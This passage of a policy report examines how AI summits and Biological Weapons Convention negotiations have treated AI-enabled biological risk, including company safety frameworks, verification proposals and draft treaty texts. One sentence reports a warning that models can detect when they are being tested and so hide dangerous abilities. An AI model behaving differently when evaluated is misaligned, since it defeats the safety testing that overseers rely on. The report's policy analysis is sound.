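The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no proposals for any. Its signatories commend the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The New Delhi declaration does not mention thresholds either. Officials may have exchanged proposals privately, but by the end of the New Delhi meeting governments had not adopted a common threshold for biological risk, or for any other severe risk, in a summit text. On the last day of the Paris summit, experts at the NTI and RAND workshop were still discussing how to set one.

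### What companies delivered

The companies' pledge produced more, although much of it was late. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reviewed the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. Its press release of 19 February 2025, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), said that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the pledge. This was a strict test, since a company could publish a framework and still fail.

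*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, later counted twelve companies with published frameworks. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI, which is from France, the host of the Paris summit. Two other signatories had published something more limited: IBM a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The list is undated, and some of these companies may have published frameworks since.

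It is harder to know how much of this was due to the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted frameworks in 2023, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the commitments as drawing on those and a similar one from Google DeepMind. It probably did more to spread the practice to other companies than to change what the leading ones did.

The frameworks have had some effect on biological risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. These companies were applying if–then rules, but each chose its own test, threshold and response, which is the problem that common thresholds were meant to solve.

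### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement is mostly about access, work, energy and the public interest. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), one of the signatories' six priorities includes making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". In the paragraph on trust and safety, the only specific danger they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". They mention the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the G20 and several other forums, but no disarmament body.

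Britain and the United States did not sign the 2025 agreement, The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain had put biological attacks on the agenda in 2023.

Both countries did endorse the New Delhi declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The endorsers include China, Russia and Iran. Other counts range from 88 to 91, probably because some governments joined late.

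The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi text. A short passage on secure and trusted AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The endorsers wrote only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. In the passage on science, where a warning about biology would have fitted best, they called for removing structural barriers to AI research infrastructure and did not discuss misuse.

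The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), an earlier draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text and does not mention biology either, so nobody removed it in a last-minute compromise. Either no government proposed mentioning biology, or the others had already rejected the proposal.

Russia and Iran accepted the summit text that does not mention biology, but had no part in the Seoul statement, which mentions the Convention. If a diplomat quoted the Seoul statement to the Working Group in Geneva, these two delegations, which most need persuading, could reply that they never agreed to it.

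### Why the emphasis moved

The first summit's narrow agenda drew criticism from the start. In July 2023, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" and said it left existing models without regulation or attention, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Later hosts could present a wider agenda partly as a correction to that narrow focus.

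France's main argument was that countries should share the benefits more fairly. The summit had five workstreams, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and only one was about trust, safety and security. The others covered public goods, jobs, culture and global governance. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had called for three initiatives:

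- a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest
- a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries
- a world AI organisation to set binding standards for AI systems and how to audit them

The third idea would have been stricter than anything agreed at Bletchley, so the French plans were not simply a retreat from regulation. But the Paris statement announces a public-interest platform and no world organisation, so the plans for access got further than the plans for binding rules.

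India made a similar argument about access. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that everyone had accepted the aim of "democratising" AI resources so that the technology could reach all of society, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* quotes him calling the summit a "grand success" and reporting more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges.

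Evidence supports the concern about access. Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably still below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Governments that have so far seen little benefit from AI have good reason to resist a summit devoted to its risks. Many developing countries make a similar argument in Geneva when they ask for more cooperation under Article X.

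Critics thought the summits had overcorrected. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the Paris meeting as a pivot to "boosterism". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticised the programme for leaving no place for companies to report on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The second criticism is stronger, because France could have followed up on those promises without giving up any of its new priorities.

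The need to widen the agenda also doesn't explain why biology disappeared completely. The Seoul Ministerial Statement covered safety, innovation and inclusion together and included wording on biological weapons, and France, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Rwanda all signed it. Vaishnaw described capability thresholds and if–then commitments as practical approaches in his foreword to the 2026 safety report. India's government evidently knew about these ideas and did not object to them in principle, but it presided over a declaration that left them out.

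This is probably partly because each host can set its own agenda. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the early hosts had expertise in the safety of advanced AI that later hosts might lack. They also worried that adding subjects such as general misinformation would draw the summits into wider political disputes.

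The memo proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. In one, countries that lead in advanced AI and the main companies would discuss its risks. In the other, a wider group would discuss public benefits. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and a small team would track earlier promises. Several of the memo's many co-authors, including Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Max Stauffer of the Simon Institute, work for groups that campaign on AI safety, so it is unsurprising that they wanted to keep the topic on the agenda.

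Two tracks might have preserved the thresholds pledge, but the group discussing biological risk would have left out most of the Convention's members, as the NTI and RAND workshop did.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is an independent review of the science. Countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, according to the chair's statement, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK AI Security Institute and the Mila institute in Montreal provide its secretariat.

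More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which gives only technical advice. Its listed members come from 29 countries, including China, Brazil and India but not the United States. The writers had full control over the content and made no policy recommendations. Although governments asked for the report, it does not necessarily represent the views of any government, so it does not count as an adopted text.

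The 2026 edition has four sections on malicious use, one of which spends about seven pages on biological and chemical risks. It also lists biological misuse among the seven most notable developments since the previous edition. It concludes that AI's growing scientific abilities have "heightened concerns" about biological weapons, and cites the companies that added safeguards before releasing new models.

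Those companies failed to rule out a danger, which is different from finding one. The trial with novices, published in the same month, found no significant benefit. But the report also warns that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. That would weaken any threshold based on test scores, whether a company or a government set it.

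*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary by a writer at the University of Virginia, describes the past year as a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. The report's own list of developments is more restrained. It is also ten months old, and some of its claims about the limits of AI models are out of date.

The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, partly to avoid repeating the work of a new UN scientific panel. This brought the report closer to the Bletchley agenda, which the later summits were moving away from.

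Some of the people involved in the side events helped to produce it. The writing group included NTI's co-author Nicole Wheeler, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. RAND and AI Safety Asia were among the reviewers. A biosecurity specialist probably has more influence over what officials read by joining the writing group than by speaking on a panel.

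Officials do not have to act on the report. In Seoul, ministers took note of the interim version and looked forward to the final one. The Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention it, although Britain's AI minister had written in the report's foreword that it would be "showcased" at the Indian summit.

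## What governments said about AI in Biological Weapons Convention meetings

Delegates in Geneva were already discussing AI in August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit. There is little public record of what governments have said about it since then. One ambitious proposal on record is an American plan to use AI to verify compliance with the treaty. The United States has promoted this plan more at side events than in the negotiations.

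### The daily reports and the UN's recordings

Most of this record comes from Richard Guthrie's daily reports, which the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) has published since 2006 for every Convention meeting open to NGOs. Each is about two pages long and usually covers a day or two of talks. Canada's foreign ministry helped pay for the coverage in August 2023, according to BWPP's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2023), but Guthrie alone is responsible for the contents. He tries to keep news and opinion apart. In BWPP's *The BWC Working Group* (2023), for instance, he puts his own views at the end under the heading "Reflections" and warns that they are personal.

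Guthrie is only one observer, though, and he leaves a lot out. In August 2025 he wrote in CBW Events that listing every country that had spoken on one topic would take too much space. He often describes an argument without naming the countries that made it. He also cannot report on closed meetings, and delegations spent most of their time on 19 and 20 August 2026 meeting privately in small groups. Guthrie openly wants a stronger treaty, which may affect how he judges the delegations that hold up the talks.

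The UN streams the public meetings and posts transcripts that can show who said what, but the UN (2026) warns that speech-recognition software produces the transcripts and that they are not official records. On 20 August 2026 the software transcribed "ICA advisory group", a proposed body for international cooperation and assistance, as "IAEA advisory group" (the IAEA is the UN's nuclear agency). It also recorded an Iranian delegate as referring to Article 30 of a treaty that has only fifteen articles. A term as short as "AI" is easy to mishear, so a word search of the transcripts would give an unreliable count of references to AI.

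### How often AI came up

The Working Group spent three days on scientific developments in August 2023. BWPP reported that when delegates gave examples of advances outside the life sciences that could change the treaty's risks and benefits, they cited AI most often. These remarks came before both the Bletchley summit and NTI's first session in Geneva, so neither event can have prompted them.

AI appears in only four of the 31 daily reports that Guthrie published on the meetings from August 2025 to August 2026.

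| Meetings | Daily reports | Mentioning AI | What Guthrie reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group, August 2025 | 12 | 1 | His own example of a technology whose implications are still emerging |
| Working Group and Meeting of States Parties, December 2025 | 7 | 2 | A pledge by President Donald Trump, and the American side event about it |
| Working Group, February 2026 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Working Group, August 2026 | 6 | 1 | The chair's opening remarks |

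Of these, only the chair's remarks were part of a formal session. Delegates may well have mentioned AI at other times, since two pages cannot cover everything said in six hours of talks. But Guthrie would probably have reported a major statement on AI, since he was interested enough in the subject to write about it himself. The table does not cover 2024, when the group discussed science in both August and December.

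The group's timetable partly explains the silence on AI. In August 2025 the group had two days to discuss scientific developments, but by lunchtime on the second day nobody else wanted to speak. Some delegates had left to help colleagues in the plastics treaty talks in the same building, and some who spoke on the draft preferred not to name particular technologies in it. From December 2025 the group edited a draft line by line, and the chair, Frederico Meyer, did not allow general statements. In February 2026 he gave each delegation three minutes for its first comment on a paragraph and two for its second, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

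A government that wanted to talk about AI in general had to wait for the annual Meeting of States Parties. The UN's *Provisional programme of work* (2025) scheduled a general debate for most of Monday and part of Tuesday, but the meeting closed on Monday without holding one.

### AI as a threat, a benefit and a tool

In 2023, delegates said AI could help someone make a pathogen more infectious or more resistant to treatment, lead to new and cheaper drugs, and help health authorities notice an outbreak sooner. All three points have come up again since. Guthrie did not name the countries that made these points, so only a few positions are attributed to a named country.

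| View of AI | Named speakers or countries | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| A new threat | Meyer, as chair (August 2026); UN Secretary-General António Guterres (December 2026) | Delegations in August 2023 |
| A benefit to share | Meyer and Guterres, in general terms | Delegations in August 2023 |
| A tool for detection or verification | United States (from September 2025) | Delegations in August 2023, on disease surveillance |

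Meyer gave the fullest statement on the threat. After mentioning the reports of AI-designed viruses, he warned that a gap might open between what the technology could do and governments' ability to prevent its misuse. "Closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters," he told delegates, according to CBW Events. He also spoke of opportunities for science and medicine. He was speaking as chair, so his remarks may not reflect Brazil's position.

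None of these reports names a country that asked for access to AI under Article X, the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation. Such a request might come from the delegations concerned with development. In August 2025 they wanted reviews of new science to support cooperation, while delegations concerned with security wanted the reviews to identify threats. Guthrie noted that neither side criticised the other. South Africa spoke for the African Group in that discussion, and China spoke for Brazil and Pakistan as well as itself.

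Countries disagree more sharply over export controls. On 20 August 2026 Cuba, Belarus and Iran wanted the group's report to refer to "obstacles" to cooperation, while Australia preferred "challenges", according to the UN transcript. The United States proposed adding that national controls on transfers of equipment, materials and scientific and technical information were important for preventing the spread of biological weapons. The argument was not about AI, but a biological design tool, or the data used to train one, could count as technical information, in which case the same countries would probably take the same sides.

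In December 2025 Iran also argued that new biological science with a significant chemical side belonged under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a position that could exclude some uses of AI from the Biological Weapons Convention. Guthrie objected that such science would fall outside both treaties if members of the chemical treaty applied the same logic. This could matter for toxins, which both treaties cover. The experts at the Trieste trial had singled out toxin design as one way to misuse AI.

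### The working papers

Guthrie lists working papers by number and country, and does not describe any of them as being about AI. A discussion of AI would most likely be in the papers on science:

| Session | On scientific developments | On the proposed science and technology mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 (most often cited) | WP.4 (United States), WP.8 (Britain), WP.12 (Iran) | WP.9 (Britain), WP.16 (Russia), WP.19 (Iran) |
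| August 2024 | WP.6 (Britain), on one or both subjects | |
| December 2024 | WP.17 (EU), on one or both subjects | |
| August 2025 | – | WP.2 (Russia) |

Delegations filed undelivered speeches as papers in December 2025, and these could also contain remarks on AI. Only one paper had come in by the start of the August 2026 session, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. A paper devoted to AI would be more substantial than a speech, but Guthrie's lists are not enough to show that any government has submitted one.

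### The American plan to verify the treaty with AI

Verification is harder for biological weapons than for nuclear or chemical ones. Inspectors can compare the amount of nuclear or chemical material that enters and leaves a plant, but this doesn't work for microbes because they reproduce and die. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures, some on-site and some off-site. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that nobody had thoroughly examined the scientific and technical aspects of verification since then.

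The United States has changed its position more than once. In 2001 it said it could not agree to any outcome of the talks on a verification protocol. In March 2023 its ambassador, Ken Ward, wanted the Working Group to identify building blocks for a later negotiation that would "finally achieve an implementation agreement for the BWC", according to BWPP. Guthrie said the country would not have taken that view for much of the previous two decades.

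At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump promised an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the ban on biological weapons. Guthrie wrote that it was unclear to outsiders where the idea had come from, but that it showed the Convention and its verification were getting more political attention.

He also had doubts about how the system would work. Trump's wording implied that countries would share it, and if its developers trained it on classified information, some of that information might leak. He asked whether governments would trust an AI system when nobody can usually see how it reached a particular answer. This second problem is probably harder. A government accused of having a secret weapons programme would want to see the evidence, and many diplomats would not be satisfied with an AI system's unexplained finding.

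Any such system would also need data, and the obvious source is the yearly reports that countries file. Countries had filed a record 117 by 9 December 2025, but many members still file none, and it is widely accepted that the reports are not detailed enough to judge compliance. Developers could add public information, but some delegations raised concerns in August 2025 about using "open sources" in verification.

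The United States presented its idea to delegates on 15 December 2025, at the lunchtime side event during the one-day Meeting of States Parties. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, gave the keynote, and a panel was to follow. The flyer, from the United States, lists three questions for discussion:

- What is AI?
- How can it help against the threat of biological weapons?
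- What does this mean for efforts to strengthen the Convention?

The first question suggests that the organisers expected many delegates to be new to the subject. The flyer claims less for AI than Trump's speech did, describing it as one of several technologies with the "potential to contribute" to carrying out, verifying and enforcing the treaty. Guthrie reported that many aspects were still unresolved. Neither he nor the organisers explained who would run the system, what data it would use or what would happen if it identified a suspect laboratory.

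In 2026 the United States held two more side events on AI, one of them with Germany. Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions do not mention the proposal, though delegations discussed verification at both. The American interventions he recorded were about the limits of verification.

In February the United States proposed that a planned group on verification cover only Articles I and II. These articles ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted, according to CBW Events. Some wanted verification to cover Article X as well, and others pointed out that the treaty has prohibitions in other articles. In August the United States raised questions about describing verification measures as "legally-binding".

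The US government may prefer a technical tool to binding inspections, which would make these positions consistent. Alternatively, the AI plan and the negotiating instructions may have come from different officials who had not connected them. Guthrie's reports do not show which explanation is correct. The August side event was about practical, near-term uses of AI, which suggests that the plan had become less ambitious since Trump's speech.

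Other governments would find it difficult to accept a system run by one country, given their positions. In a November 2025 policy paper, China called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. India wanted any arrangement to apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". An American system might meet India's condition if other countries could examine it and use it on the same terms, but that access would make it harder to include American intelligence.

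### The Secretary-General's message

Guterres went further than Meyer in connecting AI to what the Convention lacks. In his video message on 7 December 2026, the first day of the Working Group's last scheduled session, he warned that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to unleash. "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

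Guterres said the Convention has no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times. The Working Group had proposals on all three. He urged delegates to agree on their report that week, so that the 2027 Review Conference could receive it and governments could act on it without delay. He also asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough staff and money.

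In the reported parts of his message, he made no separate proposal on AI but used it as a reason to finish work that governments had begun for other reasons. Blick's *L'IA facilite le développement des armes biologiques, avertit l'ONU* (2026), a Swiss news agency story, mentions one of the oldest obstacles to that work, American resistance to verification, which began about twenty years ago. AI adds a new argument for verification but does not remove the objections that stopped the earlier talks.

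A similar appeal had failed a year earlier. In December 2025 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the group by video and then in person that failure to agree could delay progress until 2028. She also warned about rapid advances in science, though Guthrie does not report her mentioning AI. By the end of that week delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft. Guterres holds a higher office and spoke closer to the final deadline, so his message may have more influence.

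### References to AI summits and nonprofits

Guthrie's reports on the August 2023 discussion and the 2025 and 2026 meetings do not record anyone citing a nonprofit's work on AI, an AI summit, or the Seoul summit statement that mentions the Convention. The press accounts of Guterres's message do not mention any of these either.

Helen Clark, who had signed the AIxBio Global Forum's statement, welcomed delegates by video on 11 August 2025, two days before NTI presented the statement at a side event. In Guthrie's summary, she talked about the lessons of COVID-19 and the treaty's lack of money, technical staff and verification. He does not mention her discussing AI or the statement.

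Delegates sometimes cite outside work. At a session in 2023, many referred to the Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct for scientists, which Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins center and the InterAcademy Partnership had developed together. The partnership also took part in a panel on scientific advice at that session, and one NGO was allowed to speak. In August 2025 Russia pointed out that NGOs had submitted more written material than governments had, but it was arguing about how observers should take part, not about AI.

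Staff turnover makes it harder for briefings to have a lasting effect. Before the 2022 Review Conference, several people and organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. Guthrie wrote that by February 2026, perhaps only a handful of the delegates in the room had been taught this. Some of those who heard NTI's first presentation on AI in 2023 have probably moved to other posts too.

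## What the Convention's draft and adopted documents say about AI

The decisions that began the current Biological Weapons Convention talks do not mention AI. Neither does the draft final report that the Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer, circulated in October 2025. The draft would create a standing science and technology mechanism that could study AI if governments asked it to. Governments had not adopted the draft when the group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026.

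| Text | Date | Status | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Conference decisions on the Working Group and the two mechanisms | December 2022 | Adopted | None |
| Chair's proposal to set up both mechanisms | 8 December 2024 | Draft, halted | None reported |
| Rolling text | 28 July 2025 | Draft | Unclear; it named some technologies |
| Draft final report | 1 October 2025 | Draft | None |
| 29-page draft report and its revision | 1 and 12 December 2025 | Draft, about half agreed | None reported |
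| Draft for the February session | February 2026 | Draft | None reported |
| Draft for the August session, in seven revisions | August 2026 | Draft, mostly agreed | None reported |

"None reported" means that Guthrie's short, selective summaries of the text mention no wording on AI. On 18 August 2026, the chair also read out parts of about a dozen paragraphs on the science mechanism, and those parts did not mention AI.

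### From the 2022 decision to the rolling text

In paragraph 19 of its final document, the 2022 Review Conference "decides to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review relevant science and advise States Parties. Paragraph 18 uses the same phrase for a mechanism for international cooperation. The phrase sets no deadline, and its meaning is open to dispute. In August 2025 some delegates pointed out that the conference had already decided to develop the two mechanisms but had only asked the group to discuss its seven topics.

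In August 2023, the group spent a whole day discussing possible designs for a mechanism to review scientific and technological developments (Guthrie 2023, *Discussions on the possible S&T developments review mechanism*). A year later, most of the debate on science was again about the mechanism (Guthrie 2024, *Discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments*). Some delegations had wanted a small committee of experts and others a body open to every country, but over time most accepted a hybrid.

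Guthrie (2024) reported that by December 2024 delegations saw the science mechanism as more mature than the cooperation one and needed little more than an hour of plenary time to discuss it. On 8 December Meyer proposed a draft decision to set up both mechanisms. A Special Conference could have adopted it in 2025, two years before the next Review Conference. Russia stopped the plan on the second-last evening of the session by interpreting the group's mandate in a way that the plan's supporters did not share.

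Guthrie does not explain the Russian interpretation. It may have rested on paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions, under which the group adopts a report "at the completion of its work". Read strictly, this could mean that no part of the package may go ahead early. In reply, 39 countries, most of them European, submitted a working paper giving their own interpretation. Their number made little difference, because by past practice a Special Conference would also have needed consensus. As a result, the earliest likely date for any official scientific review of AI under the Convention moved from 2025 to 2027.

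Meyer left both mechanisms out of the rolling text of July 2025 to negotiate them separately. The text's section on science covered codes of conduct, guidelines, regulation and ways to spot new technologies early. According to CBW Events, some paragraphs named particular technologies, and delegates objected that the text should be "technology-agnostic". Guthrie does not list the technologies, so AI may have been among them, but if it was, Meyer had removed it by October.

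### The draft final report

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, has one annex of recommendations on the seven topics and one for each mechanism. Its closest reference to AI is the phrase "emerging and converging technologies", which appears in two paragraphs. One encourages countries to monitor these technologies and share what they learn, and the other concerns national measures to prevent their misuse.

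Several other paragraphs would cover AI without naming it:

- Countries could use "horizon-scanning" to get early warning of technologies that someone might misuse.
- The secretariat could collect the views of a wide range of experts and organise panels.
- A new working group on verification would consider scientific developments that might make new verification measures possible, which could include the American idea of an AI system.
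- Countries could hold trial runs of verification measures with industry and report the results.

These are weak commitments. The horizon-scanning and the trial runs are explicitly voluntary, and the secretariat would have to organise panels within its existing resources. Guthrie (2025) reported that in December 2025 Western European delegations argued that adding "voluntary" was unnecessary because "encourage" already implied no obligation, while Russia wanted the text to separate clearly what was obligatory from what was not. A sentence on AI in this part of the report would probably have been worded as encouragement too.

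Delegations at the December session worked from a new 29-page draft. After three days they had nearly reached the bottom of page 9, according to *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (Guthrie, 2025). They spent the last day on the cooperation mechanism and so never reached the annex on science. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (Guthrie, 2025) reported that about half the text was agreed by then and that the revised version had grown to 33 pages.

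From then on, the secretariat marked text green once delegations had agreed on it in a formal meeting, and yellow if they had agreed only informally. In February 2026, Meyer had small groups rewrite difficult paragraphs. One result was a plan to combine several databases in a single online portal, according to Guthrie (2026).

The August 2026 draft went through seven revisions, the last of them six days after the session closed. The green share rose from 90.6 per cent on the Tuesday morning to 93.1 per cent on the Friday afternoon, according to figures in CBW Events and a United Nations transcript. The hardest remaining disputes were about sanctions and export controls, the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties, money, and where the new bodies would need consensus, and none was about what science the Convention should study.

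Even if the group adopts the report, the 2027 Review Conference would still have to approve its recommendations before the mechanism could be created. Meyer warned in August that the group might need to word its decisions so that the conference could put them into effect immediately, because otherwise some would have to wait until the following conference in 2032.

### How the science mechanism would work

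According to the International Science Council (2025), which supports a permanent arrangement, the Convention has so far relied on occasional expert panels and government submissions for scientific advice. The October draft would replace this approach with a yearly cycle. The new arrangement, called the Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism, would have no power to decide policy.

1. **Governments choose the subject.** A Review Conference or Special Conference sets broad themes by consensus. The annual Meeting of States Parties may then assign specific topics within a theme.
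2. **The Review Group discusses it.** Every State Party may nominate one expert to this group, which meets for four days a year and writes a general review that includes minority views.
3. **The Reporting Committee studies it in depth.** Up to 25 experts take the Review Group's work into account, meet twice a year for three days each time, and write findings and recommendations.
4. **Governments receive the results.** Both documents go to the next annual meeting. The mechanism also prepares a broad study of new science for each Review Conference.

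The draft allows a temporary working group of up to 15 people for a question that needs special expertise. The chair of the mechanism would propose the group to all States Parties, and the proposal would pass if no country objected by a deadline (a "silence procedure"). The group would also need funding before it could start.

Governments would nominate candidates for the Reporting Committee, and the Review Conference would appoint the members after consultations, taking into account their expertise, region and gender. Members would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works similarly and also has 25 members, according to UNIDIR.

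Under the draft, Committee members should work at research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies", and defence and military organisations. The list does not include AI companies. An AI developer's employee might find it easier to join a temporary working group, which can include outside experts. Without people from AI developers, the Committee could still judge published AI research but would know little about unreleased models.

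Nonprofits would have less access than they do now, because the mechanism would meet in closed session and most observers would need the chair's written permission to attend. Organisations such as NTI or RAND might do better to persuade a government to nominate one of their staff.

The October draft is inconsistent about staff. The science annex assigns three full-time posts to the mechanism alone, whereas the main annex creates three posts to support both mechanisms and the other new tasks, which would raise the secretariat from four people to seven. Three people working only on science could follow a field like AI fairly closely, but not if they also had to run a cooperation fund.

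### What changed in August 2026

The most important change for AI was to the reporting schedule. Russia and Iran wanted the five-yearly Review Conference to consider the experts' reports. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice, and Panama, Singapore, Germany and others also wanted annual reporting, according to the automated transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Britain's objection is especially strong for AI, because parts of the report on AI from the InterAcademy Partnership's trial body were out of date within two and a half years.

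The next day, delegations agreed that the Review Group would report to States Parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. In return, the smaller Committee would report "through the Review Group", as Iran had wanted. Its 25 experts would therefore no longer send their findings directly to governments, as in the October draft, but first to the Review Group, where all 189 States Parties can have a nominee.

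How much that matters depends on what "consensus" means in the new bodies, which delegations had not settled. Guthrie explained in CBW Events that scientists often use the word for broad agreement, while diplomats mean that nobody actively objects. The October draft allowed the Review Group's reports to include minority views. This would suit AI well, because a report could include both the trial with novices and the virology test, which seem to support different conclusions. If governments apply the diplomatic meaning strictly, a single nominee could hold up a finding on AI that the other experts accept.

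Delegations also argued about conflicts of interest. Under the draft, experts would be asked to declare any activity that might affect their impartiality. Russia saw no need for the paragraph, and Meyer asked what would happen to someone who lied. India suggested making the statement voluntary. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, replied that scientists routinely declare their interests and that the purpose is not to punish them. The United States added that people with useful experience often have such interests, and that governments should know about them when they read the advice. Declaring interests seems the right approach for AI, because many of the best-informed people work for companies that any new rules would affect.

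By the end of the session, delegations had agreed on most of the procedure for appointing and replacing Committee members. They still disagreed about references to gender and geographical balance, which the United States wanted to leave out.

### How AI could become a subject of review

The most direct route is for the 2027 Review Conference to choose AI as one of the mechanism's first broad themes. States Parties could also add it later. A paragraph Meyer read out on 18 August allowed the Review Group to discuss topics the Review Conference assigned and "any additional topic approved by state parties". Delegations agreed on a revised paragraph about topics three days later. A temporary working group could look at something narrower, such as protein design tools.

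All of these routes require governments to act, and in practice one objection could block any of them. Under another August paragraph, the mechanism would report on new science to States Parties "upon their request", which suggests that the experts could not easily begin a study of AI on their own initiative. The October draft was slightly less restrictive, as it let members of each body add agenda items within that body's mandate.

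The broad study for each Review Conference is more likely to cover AI, since a serious review of new biology could hardly leave it out. But a chapter every five years would give delegates much less to work with than a yearly programme. In the public accounts of the talks, no government has objected to the mechanism studying AI. Delegations are more likely to choose another topic first, or to withhold agreement to gain something elsewhere in the talks.

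### Why the two mechanisms depend on each other

The science and cooperation mechanisms would have separate functions, and paragraphs 18 and 19 do not make either conditional on the other. But Guthrie (2025) wrote that they have become politically linked, so neither is likely to pass without the other. Delegations have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

The reason is the division over Article X. Governments concerned with security care more about scientific review, while many developing countries care more about help with peaceful biology. Countries could not have reached consensus in 2022 without an agreement to work on a cooperation mechanism. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Iran's main concern has been peaceful cooperation and technology transfer, and its main target has been sanctions. If such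 countries accepted the science mechanism alone, they would lose much of their leverage over the cooperation mechanism.

Under the October draft, a Steering Group of 20 countries would recommend cooperation projects, and a voluntary fund would pay for them. The draft encourages recipients to cover 10 per cent of the cost, or 5 per cent if they are least developed countries or small island states. In August the United States objected to wording that would let donors other than States Parties pay into the fund. The Netherlands warned that it probably would not contribute if the EU could not. The long-standing dispute over export controls is even harder to resolve.

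The events of December 2024 are good evidence of the link, because the science proposal was further along and still stopped when the joint package did. The same thing happened on a smaller scale on 18 August 2026, when Russia withheld its agreement to several sentences in the science annex until other delegations accepted a paragraph in a different annex. Two days later, according to a UN transcript, India's delegate, who was helping to broker a deal on sanctions, said that many delegations could not be seen to give way on one issue before they knew what they would get on others. A dispute about who may pay for laboratory training could therefore stop the Convention from reviewing AI.

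This link comes from the Convention and might not exist in another forum. Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of these weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. He thought scientific advice to support investigations of alleged use could fit there. That would leave out much of what the AI side events covered, such as preventing misuse. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that a failure in December could undo years of work and return the talks to where they were in 2021.

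AI might also give the two sides something to trade. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), three speakers from its November 2025 briefing proposed ways to connect AI with the draft report. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggested counting cloud computing and paid access to AI models as assistance under Article X. Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa wanted a common safety framework for biological design tools that would also give poorer regions access to the tools. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asked that the mechanism's findings on these tools reach governments early enough to guide requests for help.

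Nelson's idea is the most practical of the three. The draft's wording on the exchange of "technology" and "equipment" is probably broad enough to allow it, and a provider can monitor how people use a model in the cloud. But a provider can withdraw access, or its government can order it to. Countries that object to export controls may not consider an account that a foreign company can close a fair substitute for equipment they own.

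### Whether the text should name AI

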